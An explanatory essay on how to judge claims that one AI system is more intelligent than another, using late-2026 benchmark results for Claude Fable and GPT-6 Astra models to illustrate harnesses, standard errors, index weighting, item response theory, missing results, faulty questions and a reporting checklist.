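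This standard resembles epistemic efficiency, but it requires only that no fast strategy can exploit the system's errors without limit. A computer program can therefore meet it, even though every computable predictor is wrong at every step of some computable sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues give such a program and prove that it learns many patterns in mathematical statements, often long before it could verify them. The probabilities it assigns also become logically consistent in the limit.

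The authors call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the proven bounds on how long they take to hold are poor.

The criterion is also pass or fail, so two logical inductors get the same result even if one learns much faster. A finite test can't show whether a system passes, because changing its prices on any finite number of days doesn't change the outcome. X could lose to Y over a year of betting against each other and still be a logical inductor, even if Y is not one.

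## Comparing two current AI systems

Anthropic released its new top language model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released its own, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Testers have had more time with the previous pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and some steps of the comparison are easier to show with those two.

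The speed definition does not rank the new models, since they would give different answers to most requests. To use the remaining definitions, accuracy and total score, the buyer first has to know exactly which systems the published figures describe.

### Which systems the scores describe

*GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that the model scores 57, 55, 55, 52 and 43 on the company's Intelligence Index, from the highest reasoning setting to the lowest. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the same index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62. The 3-point gap between these two newer models is far smaller than the 14-point range across GPT-6 Astra's settings. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its maximum setting, and that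 at "xhigh" it ties with Astra at 62.

A model also needs a *harness*, the program that passes it the task, keeps track of earlier steps and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran the new OpenAI models with both a standard harness for all models and an adapter that uses features designed by the model's provider. thezvi quotes the results.

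| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% for $24,200 | 100.0% for $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% for $5,500 | 98.2% for $1,500 |

Astra leads Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, by 15.4 points with the standard harness and by 1.8 with the adapter. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the higher figure. According to Vellum, a software company, OpenAI's launch table listed that 99.9 beside a score of 30.2 for Claude Opus 5. If Opus 5 ran on the standard harness, comparing both models on that harness reduces GPT-6 Astra's lead from 69.7 points to 32.5.

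Neither harness is wrong. As with hardware, the right choice depends on whether the customer will use each model with its provider's own features.

Scores from two tests with nearly the same name can differ just as much. In Anthropic's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 69 percent with its own implementation. A buyer who took one model's score from the first source and its rival's from the second could end up ranking either model higher.

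Safeguards are part of the system too. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, and that Fable will often refuse requests about hacking or advanced biology. The 76.3 percent cybersecurity score in Anthropic's table is for Mythos, which only approved organisations can use, so someone who buys Fable can't expect the same result.

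### Looking for dominance

The best evidence on the new pair comes from a single evaluator that tested both. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports these results:

| Test | What it covers | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research workflows | Astra |
| AA-3D | Building interactive 3D scenes | Astra (1318 to 1271) |
| AA-Robotics v0.1 | Understanding, planning and acting in the physical world | Astra (79 to 75) |
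| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics reasoning | Fable |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Accuracy on factual questions | Fable |
| HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge | Fable |

Neither model dominates the other. The averages are enough to show this, because a system with a higher average on a test must have done better on at least one of its questions. Astra had the higher average on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable had the higher average on CritPt, so each did better than the other on at least one question.

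The results for the older pair are split in the same way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent with tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these figures from OpenAI's launch table. OpenAI had no motive to make its own model look worse, so the figures warrant less skepticism than a developer's usually do. GPT-6 Astra did better on a set of open mathematical problems, solving two while Fable 5.1 solved none.

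The comparison so far describes only the runs that took place. A model's answers vary from run to run, and another evaluator would have chosen other questions, so the next step is to estimate how much of a lead could be due to chance.

### How large a lead has to be

Suppose two systems answer the same 500 questions. X gets 350 right and Y gets 330, a lead of 4 percentage points. Questions that both got right or both got wrong do not affect the lead. Let b be the number of questions that only X got right, c the number that only Y got right, and n the total. The lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

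√[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n.

The same lead can therefore be more or less certain, depending on how often the systems disagree.

| Only X right | Only Y right | Standard error | 95% range for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.8 points | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| 90 | 70 | 2.5 points | −0.9 to 8.9 |
| 119 | 99 | 2.9 points | −1.8 to 9.8 |

The last row shows what to expect if X's successes were unrelated to Y's. Real systems tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones, which makes a paired comparison more precise. If an evaluator publishes only "70 percent" and "66 percent", readers can't tell which row applies. Small leads also take very long tests to detect. If the systems disagree on 16 percent of the questions, as in the first row, a test needs about 6,100 questions to distinguish a 1-point lead from zero.

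Fable 5.1 leads by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 questions. The standard error of that lead is about 1.4 points if we cautiously assume that the two models' results are unrelated, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. A system solves one by writing a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours. All models have the same tools, no internet access and the same offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Few comparisons hold this much constant. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also had the same token prices, so $300 bought about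 the same amount of work from each.

But the two systems differed on only two problems. If two equally good systems disagree on two problems, one of them will win both half the time. The chance that one system wins every disagreement falls below 5 percent only when there are at least six. Fable's score of zero also doesn't show that it can't solve such problems, since a system with a 4 percent chance of solving each one would still fail all 68 about 6 percent of the time.

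The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent, but ten questions about one document give less evidence than ten about different documents. The formula also doesn't account for which results developers choose to publish. If two equally good systems take 20 unrelated tests, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one test will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. A developer who publishes only that test misleads readers, even though the figure is accurate. thezvi describes the graphs in OpenAI's latest announcement as "somewhat selected", as such graphs always are.

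### How the Artificial Analysis index changes

A buyer who wants a single ranking can use an index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current Intelligence Index, of which three cover knowledge work and two each cover coding, science and general ability. Combining them into one score requires a choice of weights. Knowledge work would count for a third of the total if the nine tests were weighted equally, but only a quarter if the four groups were.

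The index has changed several times. In version 4.1.1, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 61.2, according to the launch table that noze reproduces. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September 2026, which added two tests of work with long documents and large projects, dropped GPQA Diamond, and gave more weight to tests with private questions. After the September changes, Artificial Analysis scored both models at 53. In version 5, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.

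GPT-6 Astra seemed to get worse and then better that autumn because the evaluator changed the index's questions and weights. The evaluator had sensible reasons, since GPQA Diamond no longer separated the best models and developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Still, a lead of 4.5 points disappeared without either model changing, so anyone who quotes a score should also give the version of the index. Comparing a new model's score with an old model's score from an earlier version is meaningless.

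Leaving a test out of an index gives it a weight of zero. Fable leads the index by 3 points, but Astra leads by 4 on AA-Robotics, which isn't in the index. If the evaluator added AA-Robotics with weight w and scaled down the other weights proportionally, the two models would tie when 3(1 − w) = 4w, or w = 3/7, about 43 percent of the index. Hardly any buyer cares that much about robotics, so including it at a realistic weight wouldn't change which model ranks first, although a change to Fable's reasoning setting would.

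*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) presents another index, covering eleven economically valuable fields, in which Astra ranks first despite being weak at software engineering. Alignment, which here means behaving as the user would want, contributes a good deal to Astra's lead. Astra scored 37.6 percent on the alignment tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3, a difference that adds 2.6 points to Astra's overall lead if all eleven fields count equally. Much of Astra's improvement in alignment came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A hospital might give those tasks even more weight, while a chip designer might leave them out.

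### How Epoch's index fills in missing scores

Evaluators rarely run every model on every test, and a plain average would punish a model for having taken the hard ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by estimating how difficult each test is and how capable each model is at the same time. The reference page *Epoch AI* identifies the method as *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for comparing people who have taken different exams. In a standard version of the model, a system with capability C is expected to get a share

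1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

of a test right, where D is the difficulty of the test and a says how sharply the test separates weak systems from strong ones. A system whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that fit all the known scores best. Only the difference between C and D matters, so the zero point and the unit of the scale are conventions, as they are for temperature.

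An invented example shows how the method ranks two systems that have no test in common. Suppose a is 0.1 for both tests. X scores 60 percent on a test of difficulty 160, which puts its capability at

160 + ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1 ≈ 164.1.

Y never took that test, but it scores 30 percent on a harder one, with a difficulty of 175. The same calculation gives Y a capability of 166.5, so Y ranks above X. This ranking is only as reliable as the two difficulty estimates, which are based on the scores of other models that took both tests. If the harder test's difficulty is 171 instead of 175, Y's capability is 162.5 and Y ranks below X.

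Such estimates improve as models share more tests. Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. According to *Epoch AI*, nobody can compare Anthropic's figures directly with Epoch's because too few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones.

Tests that are nearly solved help very little in comparing two systems. With the slope a set to 0.1, going from 50 to 51 percent corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, while going from 98 to 99 percent corresponds to 7. One ambiguous question on a nearly solved test can therefore change a system's estimated capability more than a year of small improvements on a harder test.

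Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. When Epoch calculates scores from mathematics tests alone, Astra gets a record 170. On software engineering tests alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The overall index is based on the assumption that one number per model is enough. When models have different strengths, the mix of tests determines how much each strength counts. Epoch doesn't state a weight for each subject, but adding ten mathematics tests would help Astra in much the same way as giving mathematics a larger weight.

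A lead of 2 points is also small compared with the uncertainty. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* reports a score of 159 for an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Pro, with a 90 percent interval from 155 to 161. If the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are about as uncertain, with independent errors that follow bell curves, the chance that Astra is really ahead is about 78 percent. The errors are probably not independent, because both scores depend on the same estimates of difficulty. An error in those estimates may shift both scores together without changing the gap, so Epoch would have to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

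The choice of setting also affects the comparison. The news site Aigazine reports in *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* that the index now takes each model's strongest result across all its settings. This saves readers from comparing dozens of versions, but it favours models with many settings. For example, if a model has five settings with the same true success rate, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the five measurements will on average be about 2.3 points too high.

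thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 tie on Epoch's index. Fable at its maximum setting leads on the Artificial Analysis index, and Astra leads on GDPx. All three are reasonable ways to combine test results, and they should be expected to disagree about two systems that are incomparable on accuracy and close overall.

A buyer may learn more by testing the systems on tasks like their own. Epoch's staff gave models pieces of their everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later reported that neither of these newer models, nor any of the four others tested, met the standard for an employee. For such an employer,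 which of the two is more intelligent matters less than whether either is good enough.

### Failures, missing results and faulty questions

The scores so far rely on an agreed definition of success, but different definitions can give very different results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes successfully half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored failures.

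Such large differences are possible because success rates usually fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose that each doubling of length divides the odds of success by 1.5. A system that succeeds on 60 percent of eight-hour tasks has odds of 1.5 to 1, so its odds are even after one doubling, which makes its time horizon 16 hours. If the evaluator decides to count disputed runs, about a sixth of the total, as successes, the rate rises to 77 percent and the odds to about 3.4 to 1. The odds are then even after three doublings, so the time horizon quadruples to 64 hours.

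Evaluators also differ in how they score repeated attempts. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This measure favors consistency. A system that always gets the same 60 percent of questions right scores 60 percent. A system with a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would score only about 59 percent (0.9⁵), although it gives far more correct answers. An accountant who can't check the work might prefer the first system, while most other users would be better off with the second.

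A comparison also needs a rule for missing results. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard left out the nine tasks on which a fallback model took over from Fable. If Fable averaged 50 percent on the 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would raise its average to 53.7, and zeros would lower it to 46.3. Astra's lead would be between 1.8 and 9.2 points. Astra would stay ahead regardless of Fable's results on the nine tasks as long as Fable averaged at least about 25 percent on the other 113.

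Comparing both models on the 113 tasks they share would be cleaner. Whether the other nine tasks belong in the score depends on the system being tested. They count for a customer whose requests go to the fallback model, because that customer receives its answers.

Some questions are faulty. In programming tests, for example, the program that checks submitted code may reject a correct solution. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare their models, contains such questions. If 50 of 500 questions are faulty and both systems fail all of them, X's true lead of 70 to 66 percent becomes a slightly smaller lead of 63 to 59.4 percent. But if Y was trained on the official solutions and reproduces them, faults included, it passes all 50 and scores 69.4 percent, beating X's 63 percent even though Y is worse at programming. The standard error would not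 reveal this mistake, because it would recur every time the evaluator repeated the test.

Sound questions can also stop being a fair test once their solutions are published. Since Epoch AI chose its 68 open conjectures, people and AI systems have solved 17 of them, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI in October 2026. Only solutions from the benchmark's official runs, such as GPT-6 Astra's two, count towards a model's score, but any published solution may end up in the training data of later models. Epoch suggests removing the conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. At the end of October this wasn't yet necessary, because no model tested had training data from later than June. Including a model trained on everything published by the end of October would leave only 51 conjectures, making it even harder to establish that one model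 is ahead of another.

Scores on the same benchmark depend on how it is divided into questions. Three of its 68 conjectures propose different values for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. A proof of one would refute the other two, so a system that found it could gain three points, more than GPT-6 Astra's total score, from one idea.

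### What a claim of greater intelligence should report

Someone who says that one AI system is more intelligent than another should state:

- **The definition.** Does the system give the same answers faster, do at least as well on every question, or have a better total?
- **The systems.** Give the exact version of each model, its reasoning setting, harness, tools and safeguards.
- **The questions.** Name the test and its version, say who chose it and when, and list any questions left out.
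- **The information.** Say when each model's training data ends, whether it could search the web, and whether its developer had access to the questions. Vellum notes, for instance, that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.
- **The limits.** Give the time and money allowed per question, and the hardware if speed is part of the claim.
- **The scoring.** Explain what counts as a failure, and what happens to refusals, missing answers and repeated attempts.
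- **The uncertainty.** Publish how many questions each system alone got right, along with the standard error of the difference.
- **The weights.** For a total score, list them and say how far they would have to change to reverse the order.
- **The tester.** Say who ran the test and who paid for it.
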